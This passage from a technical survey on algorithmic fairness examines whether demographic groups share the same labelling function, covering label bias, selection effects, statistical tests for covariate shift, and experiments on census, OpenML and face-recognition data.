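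Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker, so predicting cost accurately meant underestimating their needs. At the median score, Black patients' costs in the following year averaged $5,147 and White patients' $4,995. At the score that triggered automatic entry to the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that possible reasons include barriers to care and lower trust in the health system.

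They then trained new models, again without race, to predict different labels from the same kind of insurance data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

These comparisons hold the score fixed, but not all the features. Patients with the same score can have different diagnoses, so the gap in illness does not prove that the groups' labelling functions for health differ. The retrained model could identify more Black patients without knowing their race, so the features already contained some of the missing information about health. The original model was trained to predict cost, and using that information would not have helped it do so.

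### Selection into the data

Even accurate features and labels can mislead if the chance of a person's record entering the data depends on both outcome and group. Let K be 1 for the records that enter, so that the graph includes Y → K ← S. Favier and colleagues show that selection multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant for each group:

odds in the data = δ_s × true odds, where δ_s = P(K = 1 | Y = 1, S = s) / P(K = 1 | Y = 0, S = s).

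One of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations keeps 80% of the negatives in both groups, but 50% of the positives in group 0 and 25% in group 1. This multiplies the odds of a positive label by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in group 0 and by 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125 in group 1. If the true chance of a positive label at some x is 50% in both groups, it appears to be 38% in group 0 and 24% in group 1. If the true chance is 50% in group 0 and 67% in group 1, selection hides the difference, and the chance appears to be 38% in both.

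Some kinds of selection do not make labelling functions differ between groups. If selection depends only on the features and the group, it leaves each group's labelling function unchanged, because people with the same features and group are equally likely to enter the data whatever their outcome. If selection depends only on the outcome, equal labelling functions remain equal, but the probabilities are wrong. For example, if the data include 80% of positives and 40% of negatives, a true chance of 50% appears as 67% in every group.

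Favier and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a possible case of selection by outcome and group. The tax administration's fraud model used a data set that relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people were quicker to report foreign nationals than Dutch nationals for the same conduct, the data would contain too many fraudulent foreign nationals relative to fraudulent Dutch nationals.

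Lenders face a related problem because they learn whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists such "selective labels" among the known difficulties for models that support decisions. Suppose that at some x, half the applicants in each group have good references and a 0.9 chance of repaying, while the rest have a 0.5 chance, so the true chance is 0.7 in both groups. Loan officers see the references, but the data don't include them. If the officers approve everyone in group 0 but only those with good references in group 1, the chance of repaying among approved applicants is 0.7 in group 0 and 0.9 in group 1, and group 1 looks safer because it was held to a stricter standard.

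Either selection or label shift can produce a constant odds ratio between the groups, so the labelling functions in the data are not enough to determine which one did.

### What better features can restore

Defenders of the covariate-shift assumption can reply that many of these violations come from poor data. Adding savings to the data removes the difference between the borrowers in the earlier example. Averaging nine independent readings instead of using one reduces the effect of noise, and the gap in implied true values falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

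Better features can also help when the label causes the symptoms. Suppose the disease affects 35% of people exposed to a pollutant and 5% of everyone else, in both groups. If one sixth of group 0 and five sixths of group 1 have been exposed, the prevalences are 10% and 30%, as before. A clinic that also records exposure finds that, among patients with the symptoms, the chance of disease is 68% for those exposed and 17% for the others, whichever group they belong to.

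Some evidence suggests that ordinary data sets often come close to this. Liu and colleagues examined five common benchmarks built from census, health and criminal-justice records. For each, they trained a model on the largest group defined by sex and race and tested it on the smallest (white men and non-white women, respectively, in the Adult census data). The models made only a few more errors on the smallest group than the best model for that group. Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between features and label largely carries over between these groups. But they measured errors in yes/no decisions, so the underlying probabilities could still differ between groups. They also expect fewer problems with images and text than with tables, because a picture or a sentence usually contains most of the information needed to label it.

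But adding features does not always help. Suppose that at some x, half the members of each group have a disease, so covariate shift holds there. A developer adds a feature for whether the patient has seen a specialist. Among sick people, 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have seen one, because group 1 has worse access to care. Among healthy people, 20% of each group have. A patient who has seen a specialist now has an 80% chance of disease in group 0 and a 67% chance in group 1. For patients who have not, the chances are 20% and 43%. The new feature is informative in both groups, but it breaks covariate shift because it depends on both the disease and the group.

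Extra features also cannot correct a biased label. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) considers models that predict reoffending from records of rearrest, and finds that the right choice of features depends on how rearrest and reoffending are related. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents may face more arrests for the same behaviour. Adding the neighbourhood as a feature would then improve predictions of rearrest but could worsen predictions of reoffending.

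### A difference between groups is not an effect of group membership

The differences come from savings, prevalence, noisy readings, recording errors and selection. Group membership itself does not cause the true label in any of these calculations. A gap between y_0(x) and y_1(x) means group membership helps predict the label in a particular data set, but it does not explain why.

Wrongly attributing a group difference to biology can do harm. An older formula for kidney function raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, on the conjecture that they had more muscle. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, this adjustment delayed diagnoses and access to transplants. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* treats race as a social construct whose links with health reflect structural racism and inequality.

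Equal labelling functions also do not rule out an effect of group membership on the label. Suppose the feature in the original low/high population is income, the label is repayment, and employers pay people less for belonging to group 0. Group membership would then cause the 30-point gap in repayment rates, even though covariate shift holds exactly.

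## Testing whether groups share a labelling function

To test for covariate shift across groups, an analyst compares the labels of people who have the same features but belong to different groups. This is easy when there are only a few feature values. Suppose the analyst has 1,000 records from each group of the low/high population with unequal labelling functions. Among people with the value low, about 80 of the 800 in group 0 (10%) have a positive label, compared with 80 of the 200 in group 1 (40%). The standard error of the difference is less than 4 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

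The analyst must compare the two groups' labels at each feature value, not overall. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) points out that a standard test of whether two groups have the same joint distribution of features and labels may reject that hypothesis only because the groups' feature distributions differ.

### Why every test needs assumptions

If a feature is continuous, hardly any two people share a value, so the analyst must compare people whose values are similar. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that this difficulty has no general solution. A test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time in every population where covariate shift holds can do no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. Its chance of detecting any given violation is at most 5%, however large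 the violation or the sample.

The proof hides group membership in the features. Suppose the feature is income and the labelling functions differ. If the tenth decimal place of every income is changed to be even in group 0 and odd in group 1, the data are almost identical, so a typical test rejects about as often as before. But income now reveals the group, so group membership adds no information, covariate shift holds, and every rejection is a false alarm. Shah and Peters use many such encodings, so checking one particular decimal place does not solve the problem. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) proved a similar result in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* for continuous outcomes when the analyst fixes the number of records from each group in advance.

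A useful test must therefore rule out some populations, for example by assuming that the chance of a positive label changes smoothly with income. Analysts make such assumptions whenever they fit a model, and the tests below are no more reliable than the models they use.

### Comparing models trained on each group

One approach is to measure classifier disagreement directly:

1. Train one model on each group, using the same model type and settings.
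2. Apply both models to held-out records from both groups.
3. Average the absolute difference between their predictions, separately over each group's records.
4. Pool the training records, split them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and repeat the first three steps with these sets in place of the groups. Do this many times.

The random splits show how much disagreement arises from sampling noise. In the original low/high population, where the labelling functions are equal, models trained on 100 records per group would differ by about 0.07 on average over group 0's features and 0.09 over group 1's. With 10,000 records per group, these differences would be a tenth as large. Wang and colleagues used data sets with at least 8,000 records per group to limit this noise.

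Random splits slightly understate the noise, because each random set has about 50 people at each feature value, whereas each real group has only 20 people at the value that is common in the other group. Models trained on random sets of 100 would differ by about 0.05 over group 0's features and 0.07 over group 1's. A closer baseline is to keep everyone's real features and group, draw new labels from a fitted pooled model, and retrain the two models on those labels, so that covariate shift holds by construction.

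Disagreement above the baseline can also come from a model type that is too simple, as with the two straight lines fitted to one curve. Repeating the comparison with a more flexible model helps distinguish the two explanations.

### Adding group membership to a model

The analyst can also train a group-blind and a group-aware model on the same records and compare their losses on held-out data for each group. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, use this comparison to check whether each group benefits from disclosing its membership. They recommend a bootstrap test, which recalculates the difference on many random resamples of the held-out data, and a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when more groups are tested. For accuracy, they suggest McNemar's test, which considers only the people whom exactly one of the two models classifies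 correctly. Accuracy is a poor choice for testing covariate shift, though, because probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 usually lead to the same decision. Squared loss and log loss are more sensitive to such differences.

For a binary label, this comparison addresses exactly the right question. Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, note that Y is then independent of a variable given the other features if and only if that variable cannot improve predictions under squared loss. With two groups, the best possible improvement at x is

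q_0(x) · q_1(x) · (y_1(x) − y_0(x))²,

where q_s(x) is again group s's share of the people at x. The improvement is small wherever one group is rare, so an average over the whole population can hide a large difference between the groups.

A group-aware model that is too simple can mislead in either direction. In an example from Suriyakumar and colleagues, young men and old women all have positive labels, while young women and old men all have negative ones. A model without age and sex makes 50 errors, none of them on young women. A linear model that adds one score for age and another for sex makes 24 errors, all of them on young women. A developer who looked only at young women might conclude that group membership was useless, although it determines the label in this example.

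Small differences are also hard to detect this way. Lundborg and colleagues show that tests that estimate the two models' losses on separate sets of people miss improvements much smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of records. In a simple linear model, the best tests can detect improvements of around 1/n. Ignoring constants, these limits are 0.01 and 0.0001 for 10,000 records. If the groups are equally common at every feature value, they correspond to differences of 0.2 and 0.02 between the labelling functions.

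### Testing conditional independence

Shah and Peters propose a test called the generalised covariance measure. Applied to two groups, it works as follows:

1. Fit a model f(x) for the chance of a positive label, without using group membership.
2. Fit a model g(x) for the chance that a person with features x belongs to group 1.
3. For each person, calculate R = (Y − f(X)) · (S − g(X)).
4. Divide the average of R by its standard deviation and multiply by √n. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, reject covariate shift at the 5% level.

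If members of group 1 have positive labels more often than other people with the same features, the two factors of R tend to have the same sign. The expected value of R at x is q_0(x) · q_1(x) · (y_1(x) − y_0(x)). In the unequal low/high population with groups of equal size, this value is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.048 at both feature values, and 1,000 records would give a test statistic of about 7.7.

The models need not be very accurate. Apart from some technical conditions, Shah and Peters require only that the product of the models' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. But the test can miss differences that cancel out. Suppose group 1's chance of a positive label is 0.3 higher than group 0's at low feature values and 0.3 lower at high ones. If these differences cancel out, the average of R is zero, and the test won't detect them however much data it uses.

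Lundborg and colleagues designed the projected covariance measure to avoid this. They use half the data to learn where group membership appears to raise or lower the chance of a positive label, and the other half to check whether the group-blind model's errors follow that pattern. In the example, the learned pattern has opposite signs at the low and high values, so the two differences add up instead of cancelling.

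Lee and colleagues describe another approach, which reweights one group's records to match the other group's features and then trains a classifier to tell the groups apart from features and label together. After reweighting, only the labels can distinguish the groups. If the labelling functions are equal, every classifier has an accuracy of 50%. Otherwise, for a binary label, the best possible accuracy is

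½ + ½ · (labelling disagreement),

or 65% when the disagreement is 0.3. The weights are ratios of densities, and Lee and colleagues warn that very large ratios make the test unstable.

This link to labelling disagreement is useful because, with enough data, a good test will reject covariate shift over a trivial difference. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) builds a confidence interval for a measure of departure from covariate shift. The measure is based on the average total variation distance between the two groups' label distributions at the same features. For a binary label, this average distance is the labelling disagreement. *Practically significant differences between conditional distribution functions* (2025) instead tests whether a difference exceeds a threshold the analyst chooses beforehand. Either approach is more informative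 than a test of exact equality for a developer deciding whether one model is good enough for both groups.

### Reweighting the population to match one group

The tests so far do not evaluate a model already in use. Pfohl and colleagues do this by comparing a model's performance on one group with its performance on the whole population, reweighted to have that group's features. Let m_i be the model's performance on person i, such as their squared loss. For group a, the steps are:

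1. Average m_i over the members of group a.
2. Train a classifier to estimate each person's chance of belonging to group a given their features, and use it as the weight: w_i = P(S = a | X = x_i).
3. Take the weighted average over everyone, including group a: M_a = Σ w_i · m_i / Σ w_i.
4. Subtract: T_a = (average of m_i over group a) − M_a.

The weights work because, by Bayes' rule, the share of the population at x multiplied by P(S = a | X = x) is proportional to the share of group a at x. The weights lie between 0 and 1, so no record can receive a very large one. If the model is group-blind and covariate shift holds, T_a is zero apart from sampling error and errors in the weights.

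In the unequal low/high population with group 1 at 10% of the total, the pooled model's squared loss is 0.172 on group 1 and 0.190 on the reweighted population, so T_1 = −0.018. This is evidence against covariate shift, but its sign does not show which group the model harms. The negative value suggests that the pooled model does better than expected for group 1, even though it is much less accurate for that group than a separate model would be. The loss on group 1 is lower because 90% of its members at high have a positive label, which makes their outcomes easier to predict than those of other people at high.

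T_a can also be zero when covariate shift fails. If the two groups in this example are the same size, T_0 and T_1 are both exactly zero under squared loss, although the labelling functions differ by 0.3 everywhere. Compared with the population's loss, group 0's is lower at low and higher at high, and the differences cancel. Precision, the share of people with a "yes" who have a positive label, does differ, at 60% in group 0 and 84% in the reweighted population. Analysts should therefore calculate T_a for several measures of performance, as Pfohl and colleagues do.

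A bad model can completely hide a difference between the groups' labelling functions. If a model predicts 0.5 for everyone, each person's squared loss is 0.25 whatever their label, so T_a is zero for any pair of labelling functions.

### Comparing groups on shared features

Cai and colleagues reweight both groups to a shared feature distribution, which is highest where both groups are common:

P_shared(x) ∝ P_0(x) · P_1(x) / (P_0(x) + P_1(x)).

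The analyst trains a classifier to predict group membership from the features and adjusts its probabilities as if the groups were the same size. Each person's weight is their estimated chance of belonging to the other group, so people whose features are typical only of their own group get little weight. The difference in loss between the groups splits into three parts: moving from group 0's features to the shared ones, switching from group 0's labels to group 1's at those shared features, and moving from the shared features to group 1's. Only the second part is evidence against covariate shift.

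In the low/high population, half of the shared distribution is at low and half at high. The table breaks down the gap in error rates for the rule that gives "yes" at high and "no" at low, both for the original population and for a version in which group 1's chance of a positive label at high is 0.9 instead of 0.6.

| Part of the gap, in percentage points | Original population | Group 1's chance at high raised to 0.9 |
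|---|---|---|
| Group 0's features to shared features | +9 | +9 |
| Group 0's labels to group 1's labels | 0 | −15 |
| Shared features to group 1's features | +9 | 0 |
| Total (group 1 minus group 0) | +18 | −6 |

An analyst looking only at the totals would see a large gap in the original population, where covariate shift holds, and a small gap where it does not.

This method compares the groups directly, whereas the reweighted population of Pfohl and colleagues includes the group under study. When that group is a large majority, their method mostly compares it with itself, so T_a is usually small. In the example with group 1 at 10%, T_0 is 0.002. However, the shared distribution describes an artificial population, which may represent few of the people the model serves. There are also several possible shared distributions, though Cai and colleagues found that the choice changed their conclusions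 little. Differences can cancel in this method too.

### Checking calibration within groups

To check calibration, the analyst divides people into, say, ten bins by predicted probability and compares the share of positive labels in each bin with the prediction, separately for each group. Under covariate shift, a well-fitted group-blind model is calibrated in both groups. If a model is miscalibrated in one group, either the labelling functions differ or the model fits poorly.

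Calibration within each group is weak evidence that the groups share a labelling function, because people with the same score can have different features. Suppose a single feature is low for half of each group and high for the other half. In group 0, the chance of a positive label is 0.2 at low and 0.8 at high, and in group 1 these chances are reversed. If the groups are equally large, a pooled model predicts 0.5 for everyone. Half of each group has a positive label, so the model is perfectly calibrated in both, even though the labelling functions differ by 0.6 at both feature values.

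### Estimating the benefit of splitting

Wang and colleagues' Algorithm 1 estimates how much a developer could gain from split models when the loss is a group's false error rate, the larger of its false positive and false negative rates. The best group-blind classifier minimises the largest of four rates, two for each group. Searching through every possible classifier is impractical, so the algorithm searches for four weights instead:

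1. Fit three classifiers: one that predicts group membership from the features, and one for each group that predicts the label.
2. Give each of the four error rates a weight of ¼. Write μ_{s,0} for the weight on group s's false positive rate and μ_{s,1} for the weight on its false negative rate.
3. Give a "yes" at x wherever its weighted cost is lower than that of a "no":

 Σ_s μ_{s,0} · P(Y=0, S=s | x) / P(Y=0, S=s) < Σ_s μ_{s,1} · P(Y=1, S=s | x) / P(Y=1, S=s).

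4. Raise the weights of the error rates that are high under this rule, rescale the weights to add up to 1, and repeat.
5. Do the same for each group alone, with two weights.
6. Subtract the larger of the two single-group results from the four-rate result.

The method relies on the same exchange of minimum and maximum as the exact formulas for squared and absolute loss. If the analyst knows the true probabilities, the result converges to the exact benefit of splitting.

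Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 10,000 simulated people per group, rotating the two groups' labelling functions away from each other so that the true benefit of splitting rose from 0 to 0.5. The algorithm recovered the right values when it used the true probabilities. It was less exact with fitted classifiers, but still came closer to them than training group-blind and split models directly and comparing their error rates. The test conditions were favourable because a straight line separated the labels in each group and the fitted label classifiers were linear. On real data, errors in the three classifiers can look like a benefit of splitting, so it makes sense to also run the algorithm on random splits.

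### Results in simulated populations

Pfohl and colleagues' simulations cover the six kinds of difference between groups in the table of causal graphs, plus a case with little overlap. The models are gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees.

| Setting | Did group membership improve log loss? | Did controlling for X remove the group-blind model's gap in log loss? |
|---|---|---|
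| Covariate shift | No | Yes |
| Outcome, label, presentation and complex shifts | Yes | No |
| Different labelling functions, little overlap | No | Yes |

Where group membership helped, it did not improve every measure. It often raised sensitivity (the share of positives the model finds) while lowering specificity (the share of negatives it correctly rejects), or the reverse. A developer who checked only one could draw the wrong conclusion. Replacing X with Y in the weights removed the gap only for group-blind models under label shift, so the same method can help identify which kind of shift is present.

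However, the simulated violations were large. Under outcome shift, the single feature raised the chance of a positive label in one group and lowered it in the other. At a feature value of −2, the chances were 29% and 88%. The results therefore confirm the theory but give little evidence of how well the tests would detect a difference of a few percentage points among dozens of features. The confidence intervals also don't include uncertainty in the estimated weights, so they are too narrow if the classifier used to estimate the weights is unreliable.

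### Too little overlap, and biased labels

Both checks in the table gave the same results under little overlap as under covariate shift. If one group has no members at some x, its labelling function there can take any value without affecting the data. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) therefore assumes that both groups can occur at the same feature values, as do Lee and colleagues.

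Thin overlap between the groups' features is almost as limiting as no overlap. If 10,000 members of group 0 but only 10 members of group 1 have similar features, and about half of them have positive labels, the difference between the groups' positive rates has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so a test could easily miss a gap of 20 points. Before testing, an analyst should look at the estimated probability of belonging to each group given the features. Where it is close to 0 or 1, the data contain almost no evidence about whether the groups share a labelling function, and a model's predictions for the rarer group rest on the assumption that they do.

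Analysts can check overlap in the data, but label bias may not be visible there, and Pfohl and colleagues note that some errors cannot be detected in the observed data without knowing how the bias arose. When clerks miss a third of group 1's positives, as in the earlier example, their errors can exactly hide a real difference between the groups. Every test in this section would then find no difference, and more records would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Analysts would have to check the labels against another source to find the error, such as a medical re-examination of a random sample from each group.

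## Experiments on tabular data

Tabular data has one row per record and one column per feature, as in a census file or a lender's records. Researchers have used it to measure how much separate models for each group improve accuracy, first with invented or arbitrary groups and then with real demographic ones.

### Rotated groups with a known answer

Wang and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated groups, for which they could calculate the true benefit of splitting. Each person is a point on a plane, and for each group a straight line through the centre separates positive labels from negative ones. Both lines start horizontal, then turn by the same angle, group 0's anticlockwise and group 1's clockwise. Each group's points form an oval cloud slightly stretched along the group's line, so turning the lines also changes the feature distributions.

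Wang and colleagues' formula gives these values when the loss is the false error rate:

| Angle each line turns | People who would have a different label in the other group | Benefit of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 0 |
| 30° | 36% | 0.16 |
| 45° | 50% | 0.22 |
| 60° | 64% | 0.28 |
| 90° | 100% | 0.50 |

At 90° the two clouds coincide, and the benefit is exactly half the labelling disagreement. At the angles in between it is slightly less than half, because the clouds differ and a group-blind rule can match the labelling of whichever group is more common at each point.

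The best group-blind rule at those angles cuts the plane into six wedges with alternating answers, rather than dividing it with a straight line. This may be why the algorithm, which combines three fitted classifiers, gave better estimates than training group-blind and split models directly. At 45°, the obvious linear compromise is to answer "yes" above the horizontal, which has a false error rate of 0.28. An analyst who compared this rule with split models would overestimate the benefit of splitting, which is 0.22.

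### Data sets with arbitrary groups

Wang and colleagues then used 40 real data sets from OpenML, a public repository. They turned each categorical feature into a yes/no feature indicating whether a record had the most common value, and treated the first yes/no feature in each data set as group membership. Each group had between 8,000 and 10,000 records. They trained logistic regressions and repeated the experiment with decision trees that apply at most seven tests before making a prediction. They tried different weights on the two groups' losses to find the best group-blind model.

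They plotted each data set by the disagreement between the two split models and the total variation distance between the groups' features. To estimate the distance, they trained a small neural network to predict each record's group. For example, if the network assigns 70% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 to group 1, the estimate is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A network that predicts poorly underestimates the distance.

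| Classifier disagreement | Total variation distance | What the theory predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Little benefit | Little benefit in every data set |
| High | Low | A clear benefit | A large benefit in both data sets of this kind |
| High | High | Could be large or small | Some benefit in every data set with logistic regression, but little in some with trees |

The last row is the most informative because the theorem's bounds don't determine the answer there. The results fit Wang and colleagues' conjecture about richer model classes. A tree can treat separate regions of the feature space differently, while a logistic regression uses the same weights everywhere.

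Only two of the 40 data sets, numbers 122 and 1169, fell in the region where the theory can guarantee a gain. The lower bound is hard to satisfy because, even if the split models are perfect, their disagreement must be more than twice the total variation distance. If each split model has an average loss of 0.1, the disagreement must exceed twice the distance by more than 0.6. The map does not show this loss, so a data set's position in the region does not by itself establish the guarantee.

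Dwork and colleagues had run a similar experiment on 47 OpenML data sets, although the number is given as 45 in one passage of their paper. They fitted linear regressions by least squares and measured the average of the two groups' squared errors, so that each group counted equally whatever its size. They compared a group-blind model, a group-aware model and separate models for each group, which could also train on the other group's records at a reduced weight. The separate models had lower loss than the group-blind model on many data sets and higher loss on far fewer.

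Borrowing records from other groups helped the separate models. When each trained only on its own group's records, the group-aware model did significantly better on a number of data sets. Dwork and colleagues accepted groups with as few as 100 records, whereas Wang and colleagues required 8,000, so small samples could reduce accuracy much more in Dwork's earlier study.

In both studies, the "group" is an arbitrary feature rather than a demographic one. Dwork and colleagues' list includes the white king's row on a chessboard, the top-left square of a game board and an airline. A few features, such as smoking status, describe people, but the researchers took whichever suitable feature came first. The airline feature belongs to data set 1169, one of the two in Wang and colleagues' guaranteed region. The large benefit on that data set therefore seems to come from giving one airline's flights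 their own model.

Arbitrary groups are good enough for checking the theorems, which hold for any two populations. But the results cannot show how often men and women, or two ethnic groups, need different models. They may also exaggerate how much using different models usually helps, since people who compile a data set tend to choose columns they expect to help predict the label.

### Race and ethnicity in the California census

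Pfohl and colleagues compared group-blind, group-aware and split models for six racial and ethnic groups, using Census Bureau survey records from California. In one task, the models predicted whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year. In the other, they predicted whether a person aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance. All the models were gradient-boosted trees.

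| Group | People in the income task | Earning over $50,000 | People in the insurance task | With public insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 151,163 | 45% | 104,642 | 29% |
| Black | 40,764 | 33% | 41,090 | 51% |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20% | 317,534 | 39% |
| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37% | 20,734 | 32% |
| Other | 8,910 | 30% | 8,590 | 40% |
| White | 412,572 | 50% | 236,842 | 30% |

In the insurance task, group membership improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in features generally did not explain why the group-blind model performed differently on each group than on the whole population. In the income task, group membership helped less, and differences in features explained more of the differences in performance. Covariate shift therefore seems a better approximation for income than for insurance, even though the largest gap in base rates is wider for income (30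 percentage points, against 22 for insurance).

Pfohl and colleagues did not know the causal structure behind the data, so the reason for the contrast is uncertain. A plausible explanation is that the income records contain more of what determines the label. They include occupation, weekly hours, education, age and type of employer, which together are good predictors of a person's pay.

The insurance records include personal income, employment, disability and citizenship. But eligibility for Medicaid, the main public programme for Americans on low incomes, usually depends on household income and size. Someone earning $10,000 might be a student covered by a parent's private plan or a single mother of two. If one group has more people in the mother's situation among those with the same recorded features, its members are more likely to have public insurance. Household income plays the same role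 here as savings in the earlier borrower example. Groups may also differ in how often their employers offer insurance and how often eligible people apply for public coverage.

The $30,000 limit is unlikely to explain the difference between the tasks, because income is a recorded feature in the insurance task and selection by features does not change labelling functions.

The insurance features also include ancestry and whether a person was born in the United States. A flexible group-blind model could use these to guess race and ethnicity, but adding group membership still improved predictions.

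The group-blind income model was miscalibrated for the smallest group, "Other", which combines American Indians and Alaska Natives with Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders and makes up less than 1% of the income records. For this group, adding race and ethnicity as a feature did not fix the problem, but training a separate model did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group-aware model may have fitted the group poorly because it had so few of the records. A branch that helps so few people barely reduces the average loss that the model is trained to minimise. The group still had almost 9,000 records, which was enough to train a separate model.

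The practical effects may be modest. Miscalibration appeared minor in both tasks, and with this many records, even a small improvement can be distinguished from sampling noise. Pfohl and colleagues also did not use the survey's weights, so their results may not represent California's population.

### Places are not demographic groups

Liu and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that labelling functions differ in tabular data, but most of it compares places rather than demographic groups. They trained models on data from one place or year and tested them on data from another, across 169 such pairs. They then used Cai and colleagues' method to divide each fall in accuracy into the parts due to changes in the features and in the labelling function.

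In 87% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, changes in the labelling function accounted for over half the loss, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%. The table lists the seven comparisons that Liu and colleagues selected for closer study.

| Training data → test data | Label | Fall in accuracy, in points | Share due to changed labelling functions |
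|---|---|---|---|
| California → Puerto Rico | Income over $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Address a year ago | 8.3 | 82% |
| New York City → Bogotá | Taxi ride of at least 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
| California → Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 | 60% |
| New York, 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |
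| Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | Income over $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% |

The 87% figure covers only pairs with a large loss of accuracy, so it is not the share of all pairs in which the labelling function changed substantially. Pairs in which only the features change may be left out, because a flexible model may lose little accuracy on them. The pairs also overlap, since each setting trains the model on one source, such as California, and tests it in many other places.

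Only the last row compares demographic groups, and its result follows from how Liu and colleagues created the shift, which was by changing the proportions of Californians above and below 25. Because age is a feature, changing the mix of ages doesn't change the chance of a high income for people with the same feature values. The result does show that accuracy can fall by 11 points under covariate shift alone. Part of that fall could occur with any model if older people's incomes are harder to predict.

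Their comparison of real demographic groups, described earlier, gave a very different result. A model trained on the largest group was nearly as accurate for the smallest group as that group's own best model. Moving from California to Puerto Rico changes the job market, the cost of living and the main language, whereas two groups in the same state share more of these conditions.

One of those demographic benchmarks also involved predicting public insurance, the task where Pfohl and colleagues found that group membership helped. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues counted only wrong yes/no decisions, while Pfohl and colleagues also measured the quality of the predicted probabilities. The two studies also grouped people differently.

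Liu and colleagues' method for finding where two labelling functions differ could be useful for demographic groups too:

1. Reweight the records from both populations to a shared feature distribution.
2. Train one model on each population's reweighted records.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts the size of the difference between the two models' outputs.
4. Look at the branches where the predicted difference is largest.

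For income in California and Puerto Rico, the tree identified college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Liu and colleagues then added 250 Puerto Rican records to the Californian training data. Accuracy in Puerto Rico improved more when the records came from this group than when they were chosen at random.

Because of this finding, they also added English proficiency as a feature, which led to the gain in Puerto Rico described earlier. It brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so a feature that makes up for one difference between populations may do little for another.

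An expanded version of the study, revised in 2025, reached the same conclusion about labelling functions. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) covered eight data sets and 172 pairs of populations, and also found that methods designed to withstand such shifts performed no better than ordinary training. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) addresses missing variables, using 7,650 pairs of places from three census tasks. Its method uses a language model to convert each record into numbers, and can add background information about the place to make up for variables the census does not record.

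### Recent models and real groups

Much recent work on fairness with tabular data uses foundation models such as TabPFN, which was pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. The model takes labelled records and new cases together as input and can predict labels for the new cases without further training.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates such a model on 120 census tasks, which combine five labels, eight states and divisions by gender, age or race. Neither the new model nor the standard models compared with it receive group membership when they predict, so the results cannot show whether including group membership would help.

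Two other studies also focus on different questions. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compares three foundation models combined with methods for reducing gaps between groups, and finds that TabPFN generally balances accuracy and fairness better than its rival TabICL. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) examines whether TabPFN remains accurate and fair under covariate shift and misleading correlations.

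The fairness measures in this work include gaps between groups in error rates and in the share of people who get a "yes". Even the best possible model can have such gaps under covariate shift, so they do not show whether the groups need different predictions.

Earlier studies found that TabPFN, a foundation model for tabular data, was more accurate than carefully tuned tree models on many data sets with fewer than 10,000 training records. If that advantage also holds within small demographic groups, a separate model for each group would need fewer records to be worthwhile. Testing this would require comparing group-blind, group-aware and group-specific versions of the same foundation model.

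Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise between shared and split models in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*. Their method trains several models and combines their predictions, using attributes such as race and sex to find which people need different models. In tests on three real data sets with numerical outcomes, it reduced the worst-off group's error while keeping overall accuracy competitive.

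The method has a linear version and a neural version. The linear version uses the same mixture of models for everyone, so it is group-blind if the developer leaves sensitive attributes out of those models. The neural version never gives these attributes to the individual models, but uses them to choose each person's mixture. This makes it group-aware, because two people who differ only in race can get different predictions.

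## Accuracy gaps in speech and image recognition

A recording of a sentence usually contains everything a listener needs to transcribe it, and a good photograph of a skin lesion contains much of what a dermatologist needs to diagnose it, whereas a row in a table often leaves out relevant information. Covariate shift across groups is therefore a reasonable first approximation for speech and image recognition.

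When each input has only one correct label, a flexible enough model with enough data would make no errors in either group. A gap in accuracy must then come from the model or its training data. The training data may include few examples that resemble one group's speech or faces, or the model may be too small to handle every accent. One group's inputs may also be noisier, for example because of poor microphones, which makes the correct label uncertain.

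### Early audits of faces and speech

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist rated each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Official portraits are posed and evenly lit, so ambiguous faces are unlikely to explain the high error rate for darker-skinned women.

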